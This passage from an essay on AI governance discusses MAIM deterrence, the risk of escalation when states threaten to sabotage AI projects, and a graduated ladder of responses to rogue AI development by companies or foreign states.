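States would also have to decide what justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a developer advances in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AI systems that designs the next generation without human help. They add that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival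 has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

The proposed limit is clearer than "superintelligence", but developers are likely to automate their research gradually. A rival would have to judge from outside when people had stopped contributing, and might then have very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis that such a process could finish in days or weeks. They answer that under most projections it would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, the limit has to be set much earlier, while people are still doing some of the work. A state would then be threatening to attack a company for what looks like ordinary research.

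Escalation is the most serious problem. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney note that this could include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer to risk American dominance in AI rather than nuclear retaliation. If so, the threat of sabotage isn't believable, and the United States would have no reason to stop. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes better, and argue that most of the danger comes from racing towards superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

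*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race would also raise the risk of escalation, but notes that MAIM can slow AI development peacefully only if the main governments already believe in it, and someone may always be unaware of it. A government that considers its data centres civilian property could interpret the first act of sabotage as the start of a war. Deterrence theory also doesn't settle which side should make threats. According to Hatz's review, a study by Seth Baum and colleagues recommends threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks important AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. If China followed Hendrycks's approach and the United States followed Baum's, each would threaten to attack the other.

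Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja also answer, ask why the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses it, and a state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses it as well. Suppose success is worth V, the attempt costs c and sabotage works with probability q. The state gains by trying when

(1 − q) × V > c.

If V is 100 and c is 5, sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to make the attempt pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to be that reliable. A state has to spend money and time to protect its project against attack, which slows it down, and everyone else can take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM can delay a race, but a much weaker argument that it can prevent one.

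MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives three conditions for sabotage to work: others can watch for some level of AI progress, they can step in once a project reaches it, and stepping in prevents the dangerous system. The attacks on Iran cast doubt on the third condition, because the attackers hit the plants but lost track of the uranium. Similarly, bombing a data centre would destroy chips that take months to replace, but the developer could keep copies of the model weights elsewhere and resume once it found more hardware.

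### From a question to an attack

All these cases suggest that governments should settle the order of their responses before they need them. In this plan, each step is harder to reverse than the one before and needs stronger evidence:

| Step | Against a company at home | Against a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarify | Demand an explanation and order the company to keep its records | Ask for an explanation through a hotline or the treaty's own commission |
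| 2. Inspect | Send in evaluators and suspend the project until they finish | Request a short-notice inspection and a halt while it lasts |
| 3. Restrict | Cut off rented computing and block deliveries of chips | Stop exports of chips and spare parts, and ask other suppliers to do the same |
| 4. Penalise | Withdraw the company's licence and fine it | Impose sanctions and prepare to restart paused programmes |
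| 5. Disable | Get a court order and seize the machines | Sabotage the project, and use military force only as a last resort |

A slight suspicion is enough to justify a question, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state is justified only if the probability of danger is at least 50 per cent. Each message should also specify what the accused must do to end the process, because a government that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to let inspectors in.

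Restarting a paused programme deserves particular caution. In Gan's model, restarting is the entire punishment for cheating, and it restores the balance between the two countries. But it also adds a second dangerous project to the first. Keeping staff and machines ready would shorten the delay before a restart without adding that danger.

Each step also takes time. Suppose a pause has lasted two years and the follower's catch-up time is 5.74 months. If inspectors notice the violation after two months, about 16 weeks remain. Governments could spend two weeks on clarification, four on an inspection and six on restrictions, which would leave four weeks for everything else. If the catch-up time were only four months, fewer than nine weeks would remain, too few for those three steps. Governments would have to stop chip deliveries on the first day, while they were still asking questions. The risk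 of doing so is fairly low because deliveries are easy to resume if the explanation proves true.

Members also have to agree in advance on who decides how to respond. The Security Council heard about North Korea's withdrawal at once but took more than three years to impose sanctions. An AI agreement could make the first few steps automatic. For example, a government that refused an inspection would lose its chip deliveries unless the members voted to continue them. Force should never be automatic. In June 2025, the bombing of Iran began on the day inspectors were due at the new plant, and nobody has since found out what they would have seen there.

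The plan works best against a large company, because a government knows where the company is, can question its staff and can seize its computers without risking a war. Against a foreign state, the early steps still work because the state has trade and a reputation to protect, but the last step may be too dangerous to use. In both cases, the project needs so much hardware for so long that others have some time to act.

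A small group with copied model weights leaves officials almost no time to respond and very little to threaten. It has no exports to restrict or licence to lose, and it may need only a few rented machines. If officials find the group and ask for an explanation, they mostly just alert it to make more copies. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect deterrence to work on such people and want to keep them from getting dangerous capabilities.

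Governments can still act after a theft or a release, but they have to skip most of the steps. A cloud company can close a suspicious account within minutes, and police can arrest people for a planned attack without proving anything about the model. The developer can immediately tell software companies and health authorities what the missing model can do. They may then have days or weeks to prepare before someone uses it, and the developer should not let that time pass in the hope of recovering the file.
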